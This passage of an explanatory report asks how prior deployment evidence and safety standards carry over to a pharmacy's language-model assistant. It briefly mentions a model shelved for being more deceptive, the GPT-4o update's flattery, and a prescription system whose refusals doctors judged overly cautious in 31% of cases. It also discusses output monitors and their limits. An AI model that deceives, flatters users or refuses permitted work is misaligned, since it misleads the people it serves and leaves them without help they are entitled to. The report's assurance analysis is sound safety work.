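The same correction applies to automated reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged pairs of answers. By the formula, six such judges are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent ones. Using different providers hardly helped, but the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of openly available models was only 0.07. If the pharmacy had six leading models check an answer about a dose and all six approved it, their approval would count as about two independent opinions.

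## When do standards, regulators and developers accept earlier evidence in place of new tests?

The pharmacy company may not get to decide for itself how much weight to give the retailer's record. Safety standards, regulators and large model developers have rules that let earlier evidence replace some new work. These rules differ in what has to stay the same, and those written for AI rely much more on earlier tests than on earlier use.

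### The conditions for a proven-in-use argument

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. ISO 26262 adapts it to cars, and EN 50129 covers railway signalling in Europe. All three allow service history as evidence that a component is safe. The engineer has to show that the component is the same, that its earlier use was comparable to the new one, that it ran for long enough, and that the records of its failures are complete.

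*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) summarises the strict meaning of "the same" as identical compiled software on an identical processor. It adds that IEC 61508 requires a history of at least a year, and that both IEC 61508 and Part 8 of ISO 26262 set numerical limits on quantities such as the period of use and the failure rate.

The number of failure-free hours required depends on the failure rate a standard allows and the confidence level it requires. The lowest level of IEC 61508 allows about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule makes the requirement 300,000 failure-free hours, the figure Schäbe and Braband used for the Therac-25. The highest level allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so it requires 300 million. For the most critical car functions, ISO 26262 sets a limit of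 one incident in a billion hours but accepts 70% confidence. That replaces the 3 in the rule with −ln(0.3), or about 1.2, so the requirement is 1.2 billion hours.

A popular chatbot could easily meet some of these figures. If a million people each used it for six minutes a day, it would accumulate 100,000 hours of use daily and reach the hours required for the lowest level of IEC 61508 in three days. It would reach those required for the highest level in a little over eight years, but only if nobody changed the software in that time.

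EN 50129 lets a railway supplier write one safety case for a generic product, another for a type of application, and a third for a particular installation. The generic product's case lists conditions that every installation must meet, so a signalling engineer on a new line can reuse it after checking those conditions. A model's developer could try something similar for the pharmacy by listing the languages, instructions and filters under which its evidence holds. But nobody can list all the ways the model fails, so the developer can't know which conditions to include.

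### Why retraining ends the argument

Retraining changes the weights, so the component is no longer identical. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system every time they retrain a component, because they can't analyse the effects in fine detail.

The two researchers compare five ways of fitting a learned component into these standards. They rate "proven in use" as the cheapest and easiest, but give it their worst mark for the work needed after retraining, because it doesn't allow retraining. A company that finds a dangerous answer in its logs therefore has an incentive not to fix it, since retraining the model would mean it could no longer rely on its record of past use.

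Another of their approaches avoids the problem by basing the safety claim on a separate, independent monitor. If the monitor detects dangerous outputs and replaces them with a safe one, engineers can treat the learned component as if it had no safety function. After retraining, they need only test that the parts still work together. The pharmacy could use a conventional program that blocks any dose above the maximum in a drug database. That program could build up its own safety record even if the model changed every month.

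But the monitor can only stop failures that its designers know how to recognise. A program that checks maximum doses won't detect that the assistant didn't ask about a customer's other medicines. The monitor's failures also have to be independent of the model's, so a second language model would be a doubtful choice because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Learned components in cars

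ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer specification for AI in road vehicles. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. The engineers start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. From this they derive the requirement that the component correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. They also have to define the conditions in which the car will drive, report any of those conditions in which the component falls short, and assess how differences between the development computer and the car's hardware might affect safety.

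All of these steps are still necessary when another company trained the component. A team that started from a pretrained sign detector with a good record would still have to derive the 95% figure for its own car and show that the detector met it on that car's roads and hardware. The earlier record might help the team choose a detector or learn its known weaknesses, but it would not be the main evidence, because the requirement is derived from the new vehicle.

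### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets a developer do less for a new model because it resembles an older one. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, limits this provision to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The people who led the drafting assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 developers.

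The developer must first choose a "safe reference model". That model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
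3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model, separately for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference on short, up-to-date tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The exceptions are differences within a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The developer must allow a margin for measurement error and missing information.

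These tests measure abilities that somebody could misuse, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, so a high score counts against the new model. A model less capable than the reference can therefore pass this part of the comparison easily, even if it makes more mistakes.

| Duty | Model without the status | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation as part of the full assessment | Applies, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Doesn't apply |
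| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| New report every six months for the developer's most capable models | Applies, with some exceptions | Doesn't apply if the status covers every identified risk |
| Published summary of the report | Applies where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk | Doesn't apply |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. Its report must explain how both models meet the criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

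Evidence from real use plays a small part here. To serve as a reference, a model must have been through the full assessment, even if it has had millions of conversations without an incident, and incidents can still disqualify it. The exception is a model released before July 2025, which can serve as a reference without that assessment. This exception is the Code's closest equivalent to "proven in use", but it doesn't require a minimum amount of use or complete records.

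The Code also has a broader rule, under which a developer that has to repeat a model's assessment need not redo the parts that are "still appropriate". This seems sensible, although the developer must judge which parts those are.

Most of this would not help the pharmacy. The Code names four risks that every developer must assess: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but the Code was not written for harms like a wrong dose for one customer. A developer could correctly show that its new model is similarly safe on all four risks even if the model had become worse at calculating doses from children's weights.

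### Who answers for a modified model?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, a category based on what a system is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a new use can put a system in this category without any technical change. The move from shopping to pharmacy could have that effect if the new use is on the Act's list.

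Under the EU AI Act, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the main legal duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The paper adds that agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, can gradually change how they operate if they store memories between sessions, even though nobody has decided to modify them.

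The definition contains no number. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report describes the drop as relevant evidence but leaves lawyers to decide whether the company needs a new assessment.

This vagueness lets companies choose the kind of change that attracts the least attention. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might adapt a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that it hasn't substantially modified anything, even if the effect is the same as fine-tuning's. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment showed that system prompts can have a large effect.

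Two of the Act's duties for high-risk systems could help earlier evidence carry over to new products. The original provider must, where relevant, tell a company that takes over its role about known limitations and failure modes. Providers must also declare the system's expected accuracy. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that when a provider keeps retraining a system, this figure should describe the whole training procedure, because a test of one version doesn't describe the next. On that reading, if the pharmacy retrained every month, it would have to report how much accuracy varies between versions as well as how accurate the best one was. After an amendment this year, these duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

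The rules for models are already in force. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model might become the provider of a new model, and the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with a measure of computing. In the text of those guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses

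training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. A modifier that exceeds this limit usually has to document only its own modification, but if the original model poses systemic risk, it takes on all the duties for such models.

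Few companies will cross this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a model of fixed size the rule compares amounts of data. If the developer pretrained the pharmacy's model on 10 trillion words, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion. If the pharmacy then fine-tunes all the weights by going three times through 10,000 answers of 300 words each, it trains on 9 million words, and the threshold is about 370,000 times that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

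The threshold applies only to outside companies. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything the original developer does after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra share a pretraining run, they would count as one model under the guidelines, even though OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 because it was more deceptive.

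Developers must also provide information about a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The FAQ's list covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. It doesn't include usage figures or records of failures, which the pharmacy would need to assess the model's history.

### Does compute measure how much behaviour has changed?

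The amount of fine-tuning is only loosely related to how much a model's behavior changes. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models behaved very differently from one another after the same amount of fine-tuning, and the damage that Wang, Hu and colleagues measured depended on the kind of data. In both cases, the fine-tuning was far less than a third of the original training.

The European Commission expects a modification that uses this much compute to produce a significant change, which is plausible. A smaller modification could still change behaviour, and the guidelines don't claim otherwise. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and says it may revise its approach as the technology develops.

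*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (2025), a study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, describes two alternatives. A regulator could measure the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or it could use substitutes such as the amount of compute and data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a third, proposed by Hacker and Holweg, which sorts changes by type. New instructions, document search and minor fine-tuning would be insubstantial, while extensive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and the removal of safeguards would be substantial.

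Direct comparison is closest to what the pharmacy needs because it could show which answers have changed, but the company has to make the modification before anyone can tell whether it matters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) makes this point about triggers based on improved performance, though it considers improved performance a good proxy for some risks. With a compute threshold, a company knows its duties before it starts. That helps in deciding who has to file paperwork, but it provides no evidence that an old record still applies.

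### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long allowed manufacturers to sell many medical devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already sold legally, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

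The FDA's test of substantial equivalence is similar to a no-worse-than claim, but with the operational profile fixed in advance. An assistant cleared for one purpose can't serve as the predicate for an assistant with a different purpose, however good its record. A change of foundation model is harder to classify. The intended use stays the same, but a newly pretrained model may fail in ways that nobody examined in the old one, and the manufacturer would have to persuade the FDA that these failures raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

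When a manufacturer expects to update a device, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and the results a new version must achieve. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains, changes that follow the plan, such as retraining, then need no new marketing submission. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned in the initial assessment.

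Under such a plan, every version has to pass the tests again, and the old version's record doesn't count as evidence for the new one. The manufacturer avoids only the regulator's review. This suits retrained models better than a proven-in-use argument does, because it doesn't depend on the weights staying the same. It also doesn't put a company at a disadvantage for fixing a fault.

The plan has to control how many times the manufacturer may try to pass the test. Suppose the pharmacy's plan accepts a version that gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions. A version that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company retrains the model after each failed test and uses fresh questions each time, and every version is equally bad, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. That version wouldn't be good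 enough, despite its clean test result. Reporting every attempt, including the failures, would reveal the problem.

A plan can also cover only changes that somebody has anticipated. It would cover monthly retraining on new pharmacists' answers, but probably not a supplier's decision to retire the model with three months' notice, unless the manufacturer had planned for a successor without knowing what it would be like.

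### What the large developers have agreed to

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a policy on testing advanced models, and all three have signed the EU Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code therefore sets a minimum for all three. A developer must complete a full assessment before first releasing a model in the EU, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds.

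The Code's examples of such grounds match the four kinds of change to a product quite closely. They include further training after pretraining, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a material change in how people use the model or what companies build with it. A serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one also counts. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

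This treatment of incidents fits the statistics of shared failures. A developer that cites its model's similarity to an older one to avoid new tests must also count the older model's failures as evidence against the new one.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, which could depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development or the number of users. Two developers could therefore treat the same amount of additional training differently and both comply. Developers also decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement important because it prevents developers from adjusting the limit when a release is due.

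The common minimum doesn't cover every large developer. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, and it is not on the Commission's list. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show by other means that its assessments are adequate.

### Is it reasonable to test less because two models are similar?

Full assessments are slow and expensive. They require computing power and specialists, and the Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most systemic risks. If every small update needed that much work, a developer would have reason to delay a fix for a known fault or to save up many changes for one large release, which is harder to investigate when something goes wrong. A developer that can show quickly that most of a model's behaviour is unchanged has more time to examine what has changed.

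For small fine-tuned models, however, cost is a weaker reason to skip new tests. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of training procedures like its own took minutes to hours of computing, and concluded that auditors would find it harder to get access than to pay for the tests. The pharmacy would also have to pay pharmacists to read the answers, but it could still run several thousand new tests for each version.

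Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose a regulator accepts each new version if it fails at most 10% more often than the one before. After ten versions, the failure rate could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), even though every version passed. The FDA's system has this weakness because a device cleared by comparison can become the predicate, the device used for comparison, for the next one. A regulator can avoid the problem by comparing each new version with the last one that somebody examined in full.

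The Code requires a reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment. This seems to exclude models that used the exemptions, because they skipped part of it, but the Code isn't explicit about this. On that reading, a developer can't use each model that relied on the exemptions as the reference for the next. A developer might argue, though, that such a model completed everything the Code required of it. The AI Office could settle the question by stating which reading it accepts.

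Tests may also be too imprecise to detect a small change. If two models each get about 70% of 500 questions right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 percentage points either way. The margin is smaller if both models tend to get the same questions wrong, as related models often do. Without that overlap, a developer would need about 16,000 questions to reduce the margin to one point, but under the Code the tests need only be "light-weight".

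A more basic objection is that people can judge similarity only on the risks they know about. The Code refers to foreseeable scenarios and known differences. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have passed such a comparison, because the tests used to decide on its release didn't measure flattery. The expert testers' doubts might have counted as a known difference under the Code's last condition, but only if someone had linked them to a systemic risk.

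When a developer judges a new model to be similar to an earlier one, the Code removes the duties to involve outside evaluators and to publish a summary. Yet outside evaluators are one of the best ways to find a difference that the developer has overlooked. CSET criticises the limits on publication because they reduce public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. The limits also leave a company like the pharmacy with less information. Its supplier may have compared the two models carefully and recorded every difference, but the pharmacy might never see the results.

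## What must be tested and monitored again in the new product?

Without its supplier's results, the pharmacy has to decide for itself which tests to repeat. It could save a lot of work by repeating only the tests that the change affects, if it can identify them.

### Keeping the parts of a safety case that still hold

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons for believing that a product is safe enough for a particular use and setting, together with the evidence for them. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to update one without starting again. They build on AMLAS, an earlier method from the University of York, which covers a learned component's role in safety, its requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Their proposal has three steps:

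1. Write the safety case, list the assumptions it depends on, and build monitors for those that could stop being true.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, have experts trace which parts of the argument are affected.
3. Retrain the model if necessary, repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS, and update the safety case and the monitors.

For example, a company's safety case for a speech recogniser might depend on all users being adults, because the recogniser was trained only on adult voices. A monitor would check for children's voices. If it detected any, the company could retrain the model or restrict the product to adults. Picardi and colleagues also suggest watching for early signs of trouble, such as how often a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. The pharmacy could count how often its dose checker blocks an answer.

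This works well for parts of a product that people designed separately. If the pharmacy changes its drug database, it has to check the new doses and whether the assistant reads them correctly, but it can keep its evidence that the login page identifies customers.

The model is much harder to divide up. Picardi and colleagues took their idea from transfer learning, in which developers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others. They suggest that the frozen portions may need no new assurance work. But a language model's answer depends on all its layers. LoRA freezes every original weight, and the answer to any question can still change. For a fine-tuned model, then, the affected part of the safety case covers everything the model might say. Picardi and colleagues report no experiment, and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing incrementally trained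 models.

The pharmacy may not know when to start tracing, because suppliers may update a model outside the product owner's control, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The pharmacy also starts with a weaker safety argument than an aircraft maker. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. A company that buys a finished model knows little about the decisions made during the model's development and has to rely mostly on tests.

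### Running the model without using its answers

A company can collect evidence from real customers without exposing them to the model's mistakes. In a shadow deployment, or silent trial, the model receives real inputs and the company records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow deployment for high-risk uses of language models. The pharmacy could have its pharmacists answer messages as usual while the assistant drafts answers that neither they nor the customers see.

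In one hospital project, testing a model on new patients revealed a failure that earlier tests had missed. *The silent trial* (2022) describes the model, which predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. On the original data, it ranked a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one 90% of the time. On new patients, that figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blockages and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further groups of patients.

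Silent trials in hospitals are usually too small to detect rare failures. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent trials of models that predict patient deterioration lasted 4.4 months on average. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a six-month trial at one hospital covered 1,052 admissions. At that pace, collecting 30,000 cases would take about 14 years. Silent trials also have no standard method yet, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so two companies that both report a successful one may have done quite different things.

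A conversation is harder to shadow than a scan because once the pharmacist has replied, the customer responds to the pharmacist and not to the assistant's draft. The trial therefore tests one reply at a time, as deployment simulation does, and can't show whether customers would understand the assistant or act on its advice.

### A limited release with human review

The next step is to let some customers use the product while people check its decisions. Utah has allowed this since January 2026 for Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions for 191 common medicines. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no harmful renewals among these 1,250 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful renewals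 would still be 24 in 10,000.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure could not have been lower than 91%, because the second doctor saw only disputed cases. A renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved counted as a success. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

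The system did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the published results would then describe an earlier version, which would have declined the additional cases. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable medicines once the system has proved safe. The system's record can't show that adding them would be safe, because the pilot excludes them.

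After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors checking every renewal. In the second phase, Doctronic plans to have them check only 10%. That would save doctors' time, but Doctronic would then need 300,000 renewals to get 30,000 checked ones.

### A separate failure rate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a way to organise field evidence so that a large number of easy cases can't hide failures in a few hard ones. Their method divides a product's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. With their usual starting belief, the estimate for a situation is

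estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (cases + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there are no cases and approaches 0 as cases accumulate. To get an overall rate, the method weights each situation's estimate by how often it occurs. If the product can't identify which situation it is in, the evidence is split among the possible situations according to their probability. For example, a failure with an 80% chance of having happened in rain adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

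Herd and colleagues ran a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and set a failure rate for each. After 5,000 simulated uses, the estimated failure rates had settled close to the true ones. They then tested an object detector on 10,000 photographs of roads. The table shows how often the detector found the people in them.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
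|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall estimate of 65% doesn't show the problem in fog. Weighting the separate estimates also gives 65%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because some situations had very few cases. Herd and colleagues say the result for fog justifies more testing or a restriction on use. The 22 people may have appeared in only a few photographs, so the true rate in fog could be quite different from 25%.

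The company can apply the same formulas to the retailer's record. The estimated failure rate is about 1% for adult doses (95 clean conversations), 14% for children's doses (five) and 50% for interacting medicines (none). Weighted by the pharmacy's traffic, these give an overall rate of about 2.2%. If the company starts from a belief that the assistant is right 90% of the time instead of 50%, the overall rate falls to 0.45%. Almost all of this estimate comes from the starting belief, so it is not much use as a forecast. The company can still use it to decide where to test, because children's doses and interacting medicines account for about 95% of the total.

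The method has other limits for a chatbot. The photographs came with labels showing where the people were, but someone has to read chat logs to find the errors. The number of situations also grows quickly. Five age groups, 200 medicines and three languages make 3,000 situations, so 30,000 dose conversations would average only ten per situation. If the software wrongly assigns easy questions to a hard situation, that situation will look safer than it is. The method also never gives old evidence less weight, so after a change of model the company would have to decide which counts to discard.

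### A test plan for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy wants to be 95% confident that its assistant gives a harmful answer in at most 1 in 10,000 dose conversations. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 30,000 dose conversations with no harmful answer. Doses come up in 20% of conversations, so it needs about 150,000 conversations in all. If reviewers catch only half the failures, it needs twice as many.

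The company can shorten this by choosing which conversations to test. It could give the assistant dose questions that customers have already sent to its pharmacists. In the earlier example, 50% of the pharmacy's dose conversations concern adult doses, 40% children's doses and 10% interactions. A sample of 30,000 in those proportions would contain only 3,000 about interactions, which would limit the failure rate for interactions to 1 in 1,000. To get the stricter limit for every type, the company needs 30,000 conversations of each type.

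| Aim | Conversations needed in ordinary use | Conversations needed if the company selects them |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 harmful answer in 10,000 dose conversations | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| The same, if review catches half the failures | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| The same limit for each of the three types, if review catches every failure | 1,500,000 | 90,000 |

Selecting questions saves the most work for the rarest type, but it works only if the selected questions are as hard as the ones customers will ask. People may write differently to a pharmacist than to a chatbot. The questions must also differ, since asking 1,000 questions 30 times each is not equivalent to testing 30,000 separate conversations. The software that sorts conversations has to recognise dose questions. It might file "my parcel has twice as many tablets as usual, do I take two?" under deliveries, so pharmacists should read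 a random sample of conversations about other subjects too.

The full test of 30,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours if a pharmacist needs two minutes for each. The company should begin with a smaller test that would reveal a common fault. In the invented example, the model gives a harmful answer to one dose question in 200. If reviewers catch every failure, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 600 dose conversations.

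The assistant also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 20,000 dose conversations, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If it fails once in 100,000, its chance is 74%. The company should decide before the test how many failures it will accept and when it will stop. Otherwise, it might respond to one failure by extending the test to about 47,000 conversations, at which point a single failure is consistent with the target. This second chance would give an assistant that fails at exactly the permitted rate, once in 10,000 conversations, about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

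### Who would notice a harmful answer?

The model's provider, the pharmacy and the customer each see a different part of a failure. A provider that hosts the model could spot the same wrong dose in ten companies' products, but its contracts may not allow its staff to read the conversations. The pharmacy can see the whole conversation, the database search and any complaint. Only the customer knows whether she took the medicine and felt ill afterwards, and she may not suspect that the assistant gave her the wrong dose.

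Good logs help the pharmacy find the cause of a failure once it knows about the failure. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that records each step, so that engineers can tell a failed search from a badly written rule. Conversations that the system can't resolve go to human staff, who annotate them. But a customer who is confidently told the wrong dose may leave satisfied, and her conversation would never reach the staff. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that logs also change as users learn what a product can do. If customers stop asking about doses because the answers are poor, the failure count will fall even though the assistant hasn't improved.

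The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with the number of renewals and refusals, the rate at which doctors agreed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also tell patients how to complain to the state, and report every complaint and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". After about three months, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about harm that somebody connected with the system, but a patient who had a bad reaction might have told only her own doctor.

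Automated monitors can check every conversation, but none of the studies discussed here measures how many failures they miss in live use. The *SafeGene* experiments give reason for caution, since two automated judges produced rates for the same model that differed more than tenfold. The pharmacy could test its own monitor by planting 100 wrong doses in the logs, provided they were as hard to spot as real ones. If the monitor caught 50, its true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, and the company would need between 50,000 and 75,000 apparently clean dose conversations to support its claim.

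False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 dose conversations, 30,000 conversations would contain about three harmful answers. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 300 false alarms in those same conversations. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too.

Before launch, the pharmacy and its host should agree on how long each will keep the conversation logs and who may read them. If someone discovers a new kind of failure in June, the company can check March's conversations for it only if those logs still exist.

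### What should a reusable record contain?

If the pharmacy completes its tests, another company may want to reuse the results, perhaps for a hospital assistant. It could do so only if the pharmacy recorded much more than the number of conversations and complaints.

| What to record | Details | What a later company can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host, settings and the date of every change | Leave out conversations with a different model |
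| Instructions and workflow | Full text of each version, and who checks the answers | Judge whether the model would refuse or answer in the same cases |
| Tools, filters and memory | Permissions, database versions and blocked answers | Separate the model's failures from those that reached customers |
| Use by type | Number of conversations by product version, subject, language and kind of user | Recalculate the record for its own mix |
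| Detection | Share reviewed, who reviewed it, and the catch rate for each kind of failure | Correct for failures that nobody recorded |
| Failures and repairs | Every failure, near miss and failed test, including those of abandoned versions | Check its own product for the same faults |

A model's name is not enough to identify it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to leading models and found that their answers often differed from those of the official services. A company that used such a service might have a long deployment record that came from a different model than the one named.

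The record should include the workflow because it can determine whether a good model is useful. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed cases hardly better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model made separate assessments, which the model then combined. Doctors using this workflow were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

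In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes a record format that software could check automatically. Each entry lists a property, the measurement method, the result and the conditions. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the exact model, which would make it easy to notice when a record belongs to a different version. Combining entries is riskier. For two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests using the lower of their two scores as a cautious estimate. The lower score would not be cautious for a product in which both parts have to work. If one part works 80% of the time and the other 60%, both might work only 40% of the time.

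A later company will also need to sort the conversations in ways the first company didn't think of. For example, the retailer may have counted "dose questions" without separating adults from children. The pharmacy can sort the conversations again if the retailer kept them and they can be used without violating its customers' privacy.
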